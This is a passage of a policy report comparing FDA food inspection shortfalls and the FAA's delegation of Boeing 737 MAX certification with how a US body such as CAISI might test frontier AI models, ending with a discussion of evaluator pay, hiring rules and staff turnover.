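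The decline began long before the pandemic. An earlier inspector general review, summarized by Quality Assurance Magazine, found that the FDA inspected an average of 24% of food facilities a year between 2004 and 2008. The figure fell to 18% by 2017 and 13.5% by 2023. The act's first deadlines, which were two years longer than the later ones, hid the problem for a while. HHS OIG's *Challenges Remain in FDA's Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2017) found that the agency was on track to meet them, but The National Law Review's *OIG* (2017) noted that it was not inspecting more facilities than before.

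The 2025 review also shows which inspections disappeared.

| Domestic facilities | Inspected in 2017 | Yearly average, 2022–23 | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 6,942 | 4,326 | about 7,000 |
| Other | 5,653 | 5,913 | about 11,000 |

Inspections of high-risk plants fell by 38%, while inspections of other plants rose by 5%. Reclassification may explain some of this change, since plants move between the two groups. GAO counted about 17,000 high-risk plants at the end of 2023, while the inspector general counted 22,000. Even so, a risk-based agency would aim for the opposite pattern.

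The FDA told GAO that inspecting a high-risk plant costs about $28,600. The House's proposed $500 fee on roughly 75,000 domestic and 125,000 foreign facilities would have raised about $100 million a year, slightly less after a cap for companies with many sites. That could have paid for 3,500 high-risk inspections, enough to close the high-risk part of the FDA's inspection gap, which is about 3,000 inspections. The fee would have needed renewal after 2014.

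More money would not have quickly given the FDA more trained inspectors. In July 2024 the agency had 432 food investigators, 90% of its full strength. Nearly a quarter were already eligible to retire, and a replacement takes about two years to train. Lower spending also doesn't explain all of the decline in inspections. Between 2017 and 2023, spending on domestic inspections fell by 6% after inflation, while the number of facilities inspected fell by 19%. Part of the gap came from visits wasted because of poor records. Over those seven years, investigators tried to inspect 3,237 facilities that had permanently closed, though the FDA's registry records when a business cancels its registration. They also tried to inspect 8,732 facilities that were closed for the season or otherwise temporarily closed, and 88% of those were never inspected later.

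State inspectors fill part of the gap, and carried out about a third of the FDA's routine inspections under contract from 2018 to 2023. The FDA has to check their work. In an earlier report, which McDowell summarized for the law firm Kelley Drye, the inspector general told the FDA to make sure it audited enough inspections in every state. The arrangement also depends on federal money. FoodNavigator-USA's *GAO and senators slam FDA food inspection shortfalls* (2025) reported that the FDA planned to cut its funding for state and local food safety programmes.

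The FDA falls furthest short of its target on foreign inspections. It averaged 917 a year from 2018 to 2023, or 5% of the 19,200 required, and has never done more than 1,727 in a year. At $38,700 each, 19,200 inspections would cost $743 million a year, almost five times what the agency spends inspecting domestic plants. In 2023 the FDA calculated that the best number, given its other safeguards, would be 4,695, which would cost about $182 million. It did not send the analysis to Congress and does not use the number in its planning.

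### The 2025 staff cuts

When the Trump administration cut the FDA's workforce in 2025, it promised to spare food inspectors but cut the people who supported them. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, 65% of the staff in the divisions that coordinated travel and budgets left or lost their jobs. Inspectors then had to book their own flights and arrange their own visas, and at one point the agency owed them more than $1 million in expenses. By the end of July, foreign inspections were nearly 30% below the same period in the previous two years, while domestic inspections continued almost as before.

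In May 2025 the FDA told the inspector general that nearly 90 investigator posts in its food programme were vacant, and CBS News' *FDA food inspector vacancies near 20% after Trump hiring freeze* put the vacancy rate at almost one in five. Some of the investigators who retired had been training new recruits.

*‘The agency just can’t achieve what is required’* (Perrone, 2026) reports 1,140 foreign food inspections in fiscal 2025, 17% fewer than the year before. Fortune (2026), which counts differently, found 723 in fiscal 2025 and 214 in the first half of fiscal 2026. The long government shutdown in autumn 2025 probably helps explain the low 2026 figure.

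In July 2026 the FDA linked an outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, to lettuce from a Taylor Farms site in Mexico. FDA inspectors had last visited the site in 2019, and they did not return until a month after the recall. An earlier inspection might not have prevented the outbreak. Mexican authorities say they found no contamination at the farm, and the FDA retracted a faulty positive test. The month's delay is easier to connect with the cuts, since inspectors were making their own travel arrangements.

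The agency is now trying one-day inspections, which will raise its inspection totals. Former officials told Perrone that these can't replace traditional inspections, which can take a week or more when inspectors have serious problems to document. All four of the inspector general's 2025 recommendations, including timely return visits to plants with serious violations, are still listed as open on the HHS OIG website.

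### The infant formula shutdown

In February 2022 Abbott, which made about 40% of American infant formula, closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and recalled much of the formula made there. Shops ran out, and the government flew in supplies from abroad. Four babies who had drunk formula from Sturgis had fallen ill with bacterial infections, and two had died. Investigators found the bacterium they were looking for, *Cronobacter*, in the plant, but its genetic sequence did not match the samples available from the babies.

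The FDA had warnings for a year before the Sturgis plant closed. It had inspected the plant in September 2019 and skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 a former employee's complaint reached the agency through the Labor Department, and the FDA took more than fifteen months to deal with it. On 20 September 2021, the day Minnesota reported the first sick baby, FDA inspectors began a routine inspection of the plant. They noted standing water and poor hand hygiene, and production continued.

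A second, much longer complaint, which arrived on 21 October, alleged that the plant had falsified records and released formula without proper testing. The FDA's top food safety official did not see it until February, which the agency blamed partly on its mailroom. Officials interviewed the whistleblower 62 days after the complaint arrived and began a new inspection 40 days after that. A Covid outbreak among Abbott's staff caused about four weeks of the delay by postponing an inspection planned for early January. Inspectors arrived on 31 January and in less than three weeks found enough contamination to prompt the recall.

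Staffing played some part. The FDA's review later listed understaffing among the agency's problems, along with old computer systems and weak training. But the longest delays were in routing complaints and deciding what to do about them, and the FDA had no deadline for starting an urgent inspection. More inspectors would have made little difference in September 2021, when a team was already inside the plant.

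Congress responded with another quota in a December 2022 law that requires the FDA to inspect every infant formula plant each year. This protects babies from another year without inspections, but the same small group of trained investigators has to do the work.

### Why meat inspectors keep their funding

The Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) oversees most meat and poultry under separate laws dating back to 1906. Its inspectors must examine every animal before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, so a slaughter line cannot run without an inspector. Inspectors must also visit plants that only process meat, such as sausage makers, at least once a shift.

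A shortage of inspectors therefore stops production, and the industry complains to Congress at once. Automatic budget cuts hit both food agencies in March 2013. The Agriculture Department warned that it would have to send all its meat inspectors home for up to 15 days, which would close some 6,000 plants. Within four weeks Congress found $55 million to prevent the closures. According to Johnson's budget figures, the FSIS appropriation fell by 2.7% that year and the FDA's food programme by 8%. Without the $55 million, FSIS would have lost about 8% as well.

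Meat inspectors worked without pay through the 35-day government shutdown of 2018–19, while the FDA suspended most routine food inspections. FDA officials told GAO that the shutdown contributed to their backlog.

In 2015 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat, and the FDA each spent about $1.2 billion on food safety, though FSIS covered only 10% to 20% of the food supply and the FDA covered the rest. Meat inspection therefore got between four and nine times as much money for the same amount of food. The law directs that money to inspecting carcasses, whether or not they pose the most danger. Inspectors on the line look at, feel and smell the meat, which reveals disease and visible dirt but not *Salmonella*. An inspector's presence also doesn't guarantee action. Inspectors recorded 69 violations in a year at a Boar's Head plant in Virginia before its sliced meats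 caused a listeria outbreak in 2024 that killed ten people.

The department has tried to free inspectors from the line. Since 2014, poultry plants have been able to choose a system in which their own employees remove defective birds before a single federal inspector sees the rest. A similar system for pork followed in 2019. Supporters argue that inspectors are more useful taking samples and checking hygiene than looking for bruises. Critics reply that the sorters work for a company that loses money whenever the line stops. Congress kept meat inspectors in the plants, but at the new poultry system's permitted 140 birds a minute, the federal inspector has less than half a second for each bird. Under the older system, up to four inspectors shared the line and had nearly two seconds per bird.

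### Prioritizing or neglect

An agency may be using good judgement when it misses an inspection quota. Susan Mayne, who ran the FDA's food centre until 2023, told Perrone that inspections will never be the only safeguard, because the agency also checks food at the border, inspects importers and takes samples. The 19,200 target came from doubling 600 five times, with no estimate of how many visits would make imports safe. Spending $743 million a year to meet it would probably waste much of the money.

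If an agency is prioritizing, its record should show it. The agency should cut its highest-risk work last, set new dates for the inspections it postpones, and return to plants where inspectors have already found danger. Some of the FDA's record fits this pattern. The FDA sorts plants by risk, using factors in the statute, and in 2024 it postponed lower-risk inspections so that staff could reach overdue high-risk plants.

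Other evidence also suggests neglect. Inspections of high-risk plants fell, and the FDA did not set a timely new date for 19% of the high-risk plants it had missed, putting eight of them off for more than five years. It returned within six months after only 9% of serious violations, and after 8% it never returned. At one Florida plant, inspectors found listeria that they had also found on their three previous visits.

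The FDA disputes the figures on return visits because the inspector general counted from the end of the inspection, which included the time the agency spent on enforcement. GAO reports a much better result for 2023, when the FDA reviewed 98% of its most serious cases for follow-up. Both can be true because officials can review a case without visiting the plant, though they must visit to confirm that it is clean.

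If a shrinking agency sends its inspectors to the worst plants, they should find serious violations more often. But the share of FDA-inspected facilities with serious violations fell from 1.8% in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. Plants may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become less experienced or less strict, and the inspector general could not tell which. Inspecting a random sample of overdue plants would help show whether the FDA had chosen well, because those plants should have fewer violations than the ones on the regular schedule if it had. Neither audit included such a sample.

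On this evidence, the FDA is right to ignore the foreign inspection target as written, but its handling of high-risk domestic plants and known offenders looks more like neglect. Its silence about the 4,695 figure also matters, because Congress cannot fund a sensible number of inspections if the agency doesn't tell it what that number is.

### What this means for AI testing

No statute lists the models that CAISI must test or says how often, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it has missed. CAISI could fix this with little effort by publishing a list of the models and major updates it considers worth testing, with a test date for each one or the reason it was left out.

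The FDA's foreign inspections collapsed because they depended on travel staff, while domestic ones continued. This suggests that AI evaluation will have gaps where the work needs volunteers, secure rooms or specialists from other agencies, as uplift studies and much of the testing for biological weapons do. Hacking tests that run as software are likely to continue. Follow-up work is also vulnerable, because a small body that has reported on a new model has little time to test the next update or check that the developer has fixed a weak safeguard. Models that a company uses only internally are easy to miss because no release date prompts a test.

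If developers released 40 models and major updates a year that deserved a test, CAISI's target of eight reports for 2027 would cover a fifth of them. Developers would replace most of the others before CAISI could test them.

If developers could not release a model until CAISI had tested it, just as slaughterhouses cannot sell meat without inspection, they would have a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget. Delay would also do less harm than it did with infant formula, since customers could keep using the previous model. But if CAISI could test 16 models a year and developers submitted 40, the queue would grow by 24 a year, and after one year a newly submitted model would wait 18 months. Chinese developers would keep publishing models that anyone can download. Congress could end the delay by funding more testing, but it would be cheaper to grant exemptions, let developers' own staff run the tests,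 or accept a test that takes an afternoon.

The rule would probably attract funding only if it began with a handful of the most capable models, few enough for existing staff to almost keep up, and if the law specified what each test must include at a minimum. Letting developers release a model after a deadline, even if testing was unfinished, would limit the delay, but it would also remove most of the pressure to pay for more testers.

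## How aviation regulators came to rely on manufacturers' engineers

When inspections delay an industry, a regulator can cheaply reduce the delays by letting companies' own employees do some of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done this for decades under an arrangement called delegation. Employees of Boeing and other manufacturers review much of the evidence that an aircraft is safe and sign many of the approvals on the agency's behalf.

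Flying became much safer during those decades. Then two new Boeing airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators spent years working out why the FAA had approved the aircraft, and a staff shortage was only part of the reason.

### From individual engineers to company units

The federal government has used private citizens to examine aircraft since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that established the present system. In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor began to appoint individual "designees", who could be engineers at a manufacturer. These engineers could confirm, for example, that a wing part met the federal standard, while the manufacturer still paid their salaries.

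In the 1950s the aircraft industry outgrew the government's capacity to certify small aeroplanes, engines and propellers, so the government began delegating certification authority to whole companies. Congress included the power to delegate in the 1958 law that created the FAA, and the agency later added separate delegation schemes for alterations and repairs. By 1993 the government's certification work had grown fivefold in fifty years.

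The 2005 rule replaced the various company schemes with a single one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA authorizes a company, which then sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. The company selects the unit's members and pays them. The FAA planned to review the choices at first, but expected that experienced companies would eventually choose without its review. Boeing and others objected even to the initial review, arguing that the agency was supposed to oversee organizations, not individuals.

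Fourteen of the 36 commenters opposed the rule, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. Some said the agency should hire more inspectors instead. The FAA replied that the programme took no money away from hiring, and that companies' approvals were as good as its own.

Boeing received its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2009, which changed who its engineers answered to. Previously, a designee with doubts about a design could raise them with the FAA engineer who supervised the work. Under ODA, Boeing's engineers normally raised them with a manager in the company's ODA unit, who dealt with the FAA.

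### What the FAA keeps for itself

A manufacturer with a new design first agrees with the FAA which safety rules apply. It then writes certification plans, which describe the tests and analyses that will show each part of the aircraft meets those rules. The FAA decides which plans to oversee itself and which to delegate. Boeing's engineers run most of the tests either way, but delegation determines who reviews the results and signs off on compliance.

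Once the findings are complete, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA can also delegate the issuing of airworthiness certificates.

The FAA must always be directly involved in some decisions, such as whether a design that departs from a rule is equally safe. For everything else, it considers how new the technology is and how much it trusts the company. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a unit member may not issue an approval until the FAA has made any findings it has reserved for itself. The company must protect unit members from interference and conflicting duties, audit the unit, and keep the audit results for five years.

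The FAA can inspect the company's premises and records at any time, and can suspend or end the authorization for any reason. The law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* describes how an FAA team assigned to each company approves its procedures, reviews its work and can narrow its authority. The FAA needs staff to use these powers, and at the time of the crashes, the office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 people, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500.

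### The cost of doing the work itself

Seventeen days after the second crash, a senator asked the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, whether the agency could certify aircraft without the manufacturers' own units. Elwell said it would need roughly 10,000 more employees and about $1.8 billion (Senate Commerce Committee hearing transcript, *The State of Airline Safety*, 2023). The FAA's certification service then employed about 1,300 people, and the whole agency's budget was around $17.5 billion.

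Elwell did not explain the estimate, which covers replacing all 79 organizations that held an authorization. Few critics of delegation wanted to go that far. At $180,000 per employee, replacing Boeing's unit one for one would cost $270 million a year. Doubling the FAA's Boeing office would cost about $8 million, less than half of one percent of Elwell's figure, and could have improved the agency's oversight considerably.

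Elwell also told the senators that company units were not a way to stretch the agency's resources. But he wrote in his statement for the same hearing that delegation lets the FAA "leverage its resources", and slides for a later FAA webinar listed the same aim first in their vision for the system. Saving staff time is a legitimate reason to delegate, but it becomes a problem if an agency needs the help so much that it cannot withdraw delegation from a company that performs badly.

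Congress had also pushed for more delegation. A law of 5 October 2018, now part of the U.S. Code's *Organization designation authorizations*, required the FAA to delegate fully the functions in a company's approved manual unless the agency found a safety or public-interest reason not to. The first of the two aircraft crashed 24 days later. The law came too late to affect that aircraft's certification, but it shows how little concern there was about delegation at the time.

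### How the FAA approved the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

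Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training, so it had a financial reason to describe MCAS as a minor addition.

In its original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots hardly ever make, and could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. The FAA initially kept the review of MCAS for itself because the system was new. Elwell told the senators that the agency released the review to Boeing's unit once it was satisfied with the unit's expertise. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, or 87%. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that these included the plans that covered MCAS.

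In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, at which the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The limit on that movement rose to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original figure. The new version could activate repeatedly based on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) treated the single sensor, the repeated activation and the extent of the movement as separate safety issues.

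The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, published a history of the 737 MAX's certification in June 2020. It found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change to MCAS, but Boeing did not send the agency new certification documents explaining it. The FAA's key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they had been unaware of the change. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and its engineers did not examine the system in detail until early 2019.

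By then Lion Air Flight 610 had crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots struggled to raise it. In March 2019 MCAS activated in a similar way on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died.

People inside Boeing had known about some of the weaknesses for years. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2013 plan to present MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification and training work. A member of the unit that acted for the FAA agreed with the plan. In 2015, another member of the unit asked whether MCAS was vulnerable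 to the failure of a single sensor.

A Boeing test pilot had also taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing did not pass these warnings to the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

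### How far more staff would have helped

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" assigned to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019). However, Burleson (2019), testifying for the FAA, said that its engineers and test pilots put in 110,000 hours over five years. The agency also took part in 133 of the 297 test flights.

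Those hours equal about twelve people working full time for five years. With so few people to review an entire airliner, the FAA had to rely on Boeing to point out what had changed. A larger team would have been more likely to notice that the MCAS in the test aircraft no longer matched the version described in the documents.

Extra staff would also have needed the right expertise. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's view that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), the agency's requirements had also not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft. The safety of MCAS depended on how a sensor, software, a moving surface and a tired or startled pilot interacted, so a specialist in any one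 of these could have approved that part and missed the danger.

The agency's flight-test staff had heard about the change, so they already had some of the information its certification engineers lacked. The agency could have passed this on to the engineers without extra money by requiring anyone who learned of a significant design change to report it to everyone who had reviewed the old version.

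A separate problem was that FAA managers overruled their own specialists. The House Transportation Committee describes two cases. In the first, specialists objected that debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that a redesign was impractical. In the second, specialists objected when Boeing removed foil that helped protect the 787's wings from lightning. Managers sided with Boeing, which had already built some 787s without the foil.

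Neither decision contributed to the crashes. In both cases the managers sided with the company, and hiring more specialists would not have changed that, though managers do sometimes have to settle technical disputes and specialists can be wrong. The committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Elwell had spent seven years at industry associations between two periods at the FAA, a common career path in aviation.

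The FAA's response to the first crash is harder to blame on a shortage of staff or knowledge. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of an emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

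The most important failure with MCAS was probably that Boeing withheld information. The staff shortage made the omission harder to notice, and delegation meant that the people best placed to report it worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of the unit members who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA could have anticipated this. Calvin Scovel, then the Transportation Department's inspector general, told the 2019 Senate hearing that companies' own audits had found such concerns at two Boeing sites and at Bell Helicopter in 2013 and 2014. His office had recommended in 2015 that the FAA use those audits in its oversight, and the agency agreed. In February 2021, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded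 that Boeing's unit was still not independent enough. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* cites the same auditors as saying that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The agency therefore needed to change the process as well as enforce it.

### The 2020 reform law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, the FAA has had to approve each new member of an aircraft designer's unit since January 2022. The act also lets unit members speak directly to the FAA and penalizes supervisors who interfere with their work.

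Other provisions respond to MCAS. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists. At Elwell's rate, that would pay for 150 people, though Congress still had to appropriate the money.

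The next serious failure was a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. Accident investigators found that workers had opened the panel during production and closed it without its four bolts. Nobody had recorded the job, so it wasn't inspected.

The FAA took over final approval of every MAX in 2019 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), so government inspectors, rather than Boeing employees, had cleared the Alaska aircraft a few months before the accident. By then, the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been. Taking back the last check did little to catch a fault that had occurred several steps earlier and left no paperwork.

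The FAA then sent more inspectors to the factory and limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. In a six-week audit, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks. The inspector general reported in October 2024 that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective.

Pressure on the unit continued after the reforms. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for Boeing, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a unit member to approve a MAX that the member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

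That same month, the FAA began to return some of the authority to Boeing. FAA and Boeing inspectors alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, whose approvals the agency had taken over in 2022. According to Funk, the two groups reached similar findings. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that Boeing regained the authority for all aircraft of both types in July 2026, after an eight-month safety review. By then, the production limit had risen to 47 a month.

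Having Boeing and FAA inspectors take turns was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's were as strict, although the two groups examined different aircraft and both knew that the FAA would compare the results. The decision covers only the approval of finished aircraft, and the 2020 limits on delegating design work still apply. Delegation is expanding elsewhere, with a revised order in November 2025 that let authorized companies take on some pilot certification, according to NBAA (2025), a business aviation association.

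### The case for delegation

Aviation's safety record is a strong argument for delegation. Elwell told the Senate that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997. In the previous ten years, American airlines had lost one passenger in more than 90 million flights. A Senate Commerce Committee report describes 2017 as the safest year on record for aviation worldwide, with 12.2 deaths per billion passengers. The FAA relied heavily on manufacturers throughout that period, and Elwell said Europe's regulator relied on them even more.

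Manufacturers also know things that a regulator cannot easily learn. A Boeing engineer may spend years on one control system with daily access to its designers, simulators and test results, while an FAA engineer has to follow many systems with much less access to each. The agency could hire people from Boeing, but their knowledge would start to date once they left. Even with 10,000 more employees, the FAA would have to start from the manufacturer's data, and a larger team given incomplete documents about MCAS might have made the same mistake.

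Delegation gives some company engineers a legal duty to the public that they would not otherwise have. It also frees the FAA from routine approvals, so its specialists can concentrate on unfamiliar designs. Without it, new aircraft would take longer to certify, including those that are safer than the ones they replace.

The safety record is limited evidence for delegation because engines also became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and airlines shared reports of near misses. The government also delegated work in the 1960s and 1970s, when crashes were far more common. The record shows that a country can delegate a great deal and still fly safely, but not how much delegation is best. The argument that delegation frees specialists to work on new technology also depends on the agency reviewing that technology itself, and the FAA delegated its review of MCAS to Boeing.

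The better argument for delegation is that nobody has found a way to certify an airliner without depending on the people who designed it. A regulator therefore has to decide which parts to check itself and how to find out when the designers are wrong. Judging by the MAX, the FAA delegated too much and had too few people to oversee that work, but ending delegation altogether would have been a serious mistake.

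### What AI testing has and lacks

AI developers already run most of the tests on their own models. No regulator delegated this task to them, and no public body in the United States or Britain has the power to take it away. The table compares the main safeguards in American aviation with those for frontier models.

| Safeguard | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical findings reserved for the government | Yes, for every new design | None before release; the EU AI Office can choose to evaluate a model |
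| Company testers with a duty to the regulator | Yes, when they act for the FAA | No, they answer to their employer |
| Protected reporting | Direct access to the FAA and penalties for interference | Some whistleblower laws, including the EU's, but no special status for testers |
| Inspection without the company's consent | At any time | Only in the EU, under set conditions |
| Government staff able to repeat a test | Some, often with the manufacturer's equipment | Some, if they have access to the model |

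AI bodies could expand repeat testing more easily than any other safeguard. The FAA often needs the manufacturer's simulator or aircraft to repeat a test, and the company can influence the test. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. An AI body can run its own copy of a test, either on its own computers or through a connection to the developer's, without telling the developer which tests it has chosen.

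Even a small team could check a developer's results this way. Suppose a developer reports 200 test results and 20 are wrong. A public body that repeats ten randomly chosen tests has a 66% chance of catching at least one error, and repeating twenty raises the chance to 89%. These checks would discourage false reporting, but they would not reveal a danger that the developer never tested for or chose to leave out of its report, which was the FAA's main problem with MCAS.

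The 2016 change to MCAS has a close parallel in AI. Government testers may receive a model weeks before release, while the developer is still training it or adjusting its safeguards, so the released version could behave differently from the one they tested. Developers could record a digital fingerprint of the tested version (a short code calculated from the model's files) and report any later change that might affect the results. They would also need to report changes to the surrounding software, which the fingerprint would not cover. This would cost very little, and the AI bodies could ask for it in their existing voluntary agreements.

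Reserving critical tests for the government would be harder. A government could have its own staff run a few, such as tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons, and leave routine ones to the developer. But if CAISI reserved more tests than its roughly 22 people could run, it would soon face the same pressure the FAA did to delegate them, whether to the developer's employees or to an auditor the developer paid.

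Protecting the testers would require legislation. AI developers' safety staff are often the first to know that a result is worrying or that a deadline has cut an evaluation short. A law could give a few named employees at each company the right to speak to the public body without permission, and penalize managers who punish them for doing so. Boeing's experience suggests that the law should also cover decisions about pay and layoffs, and that the public body should survey these employees itself. The body would need someone with enough technical knowledge to understand what they report.

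Boeing needed approvals to deliver aircraft, so when the FAA took away its authority to issue them, Boeing had a commercial reason to earn that authority back, even though this took until 2026. Unless Congress required approval before a model's release, CAISI would have nothing comparable to withhold from a developer that obstructed its own testers or gave an incomplete account of a model.

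## Hiring and keeping evaluation specialists

A government can check a developer's tests only if it employs people who could have run those tests themselves. Few people have the skills to do so, and most of them could earn far more at a developer. A public body can cope with this if its specialists stay long enough to learn the work and teach it to others. NIST lost more than 700 people in 2025, and low pay was probably not the main reason.

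### What governments and developers pay

In February 2026 CAISI advertised for a technical evaluator at $121,785 to $197,200 a year, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The upper figure is the 2026 ceiling of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. IFP argues that CAISI must pay its team leads and senior researchers more than this. It could do so through the government's special grades for senior scientists, which stop at about $228,000, or through the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the usual competitive hiring rules. Bonuses can also raise pay, but a General Schedule employee generally cannot receive more than about $253,000 in a year.

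Developers pay much more than governments. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. That is a senior management job, so its salary exaggerates the pay gap for an ordinary evaluator. Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers, a more comparable job, commonly offered more than $300,000 before shares.

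Raising the pay of ten CAISI engineers from the federal ceiling to $300,000 would add about $1 million a year in salaries, a tenth of the center's budget. That is a lot for CAISI, but finding the money would probably be easier than finding a legal way to pay salaries above the ceiling.

Britain uses an allowance to pay technical staff more than its civil service pay scale permits. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for technical staff, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, £74,605 of this is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, which makes the top contribution about £21,600. It would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted towards the pension.

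The EU AI Office has hired many of its technology specialists as contract agents, in the grade group for university graduates. Their basic pay is roughly €4,000 to €9,000 a month, depending on grade and experience. They pay EU tax instead of national income tax, and many who move from abroad get an extra 16%, both of which raise their take-home pay. The Commission can generally employ them for no more than six years.

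| Post | Yearly pay before pension, bonuses and shares |
|---|---|
| CAISI technical evaluator, 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 |
| US senior scientific grades, 2026 | up to about $228,000 |
| UK AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 |
| EU contract agent, graduate grades | roughly €48,000–€108,000 |
| Anthropic research engineer, 2025 | commonly above $300,000 |
| OpenAI head of preparedness, 2025 | $555,000 |

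At $1.30 to the pound, the AI Security Institute's top offer is about $188,500, slightly less than the American pay ceiling. Britain has therefore built a much larger technical team than CAISI's without paying higher salaries.

### Hiring rules and security clearance

CAISI can hire faster than most of the federal government. NIST advertised the February post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when it faces a "severe shortage of candidates". Applications closed after 20 days. The authority doesn't raise the salary, and it helps little if an agency lacks the permission or money to hire.

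Permission to hire has been uncertain since January 2025, when the administration froze federal hiring. The freeze has exemptions, including for national security, and CAISI seemed to be growing at the end of that year. In December, it was looking for experts to help with seventeen tasks from the AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. By 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, its careers page showed that neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the partnerships team was hiring (NIST, 2026). CAISI's next budget was still unsettled, and its loan was running out.

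Security clearance requirements further reduce the number of eligible candidates. One NIST notice for a cyber specialist at CAISI required a current top-secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. Hiring someone who already has this clearance avoids a background investigation that can take many months. But the requirement excludes almost everyone who has worked only at a university or an AI developer, where most people learn to get the best performance from frontier models. Federal agencies can also generally hire only US citizens, and many researchers in the field are foreign.

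Britain has looser rules. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page says that it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, and that some roles need no national security vetting. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to London from abroad can therefore start on unclassified tests immediately, but may wait years to work with the intelligence agencies. For an organisation that needs both machine-learning engineers and weapons specialists, this seems better than requiring everyone to qualify for secret work.

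### A simple model of turnover

Suppose that each year a body loses a share *a* of its staff and hires *h* people. Its number of staff, *S*, stops changing when departures equal hires, so *aS* = *h*, or *S* = *h*/*a*. Of the people it hired *T* years ago, a share (1−*a*)^*T* are still there. Once the body has settled at a constant size, this is also the share of all staff with more than *T* years' service.

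The table applies this to a staff of 22, the number CAISI's $10 million would fund under IFP's cost assumptions. The last column assumes that five people cover a subject such as biology and that each decides independently whether to leave.

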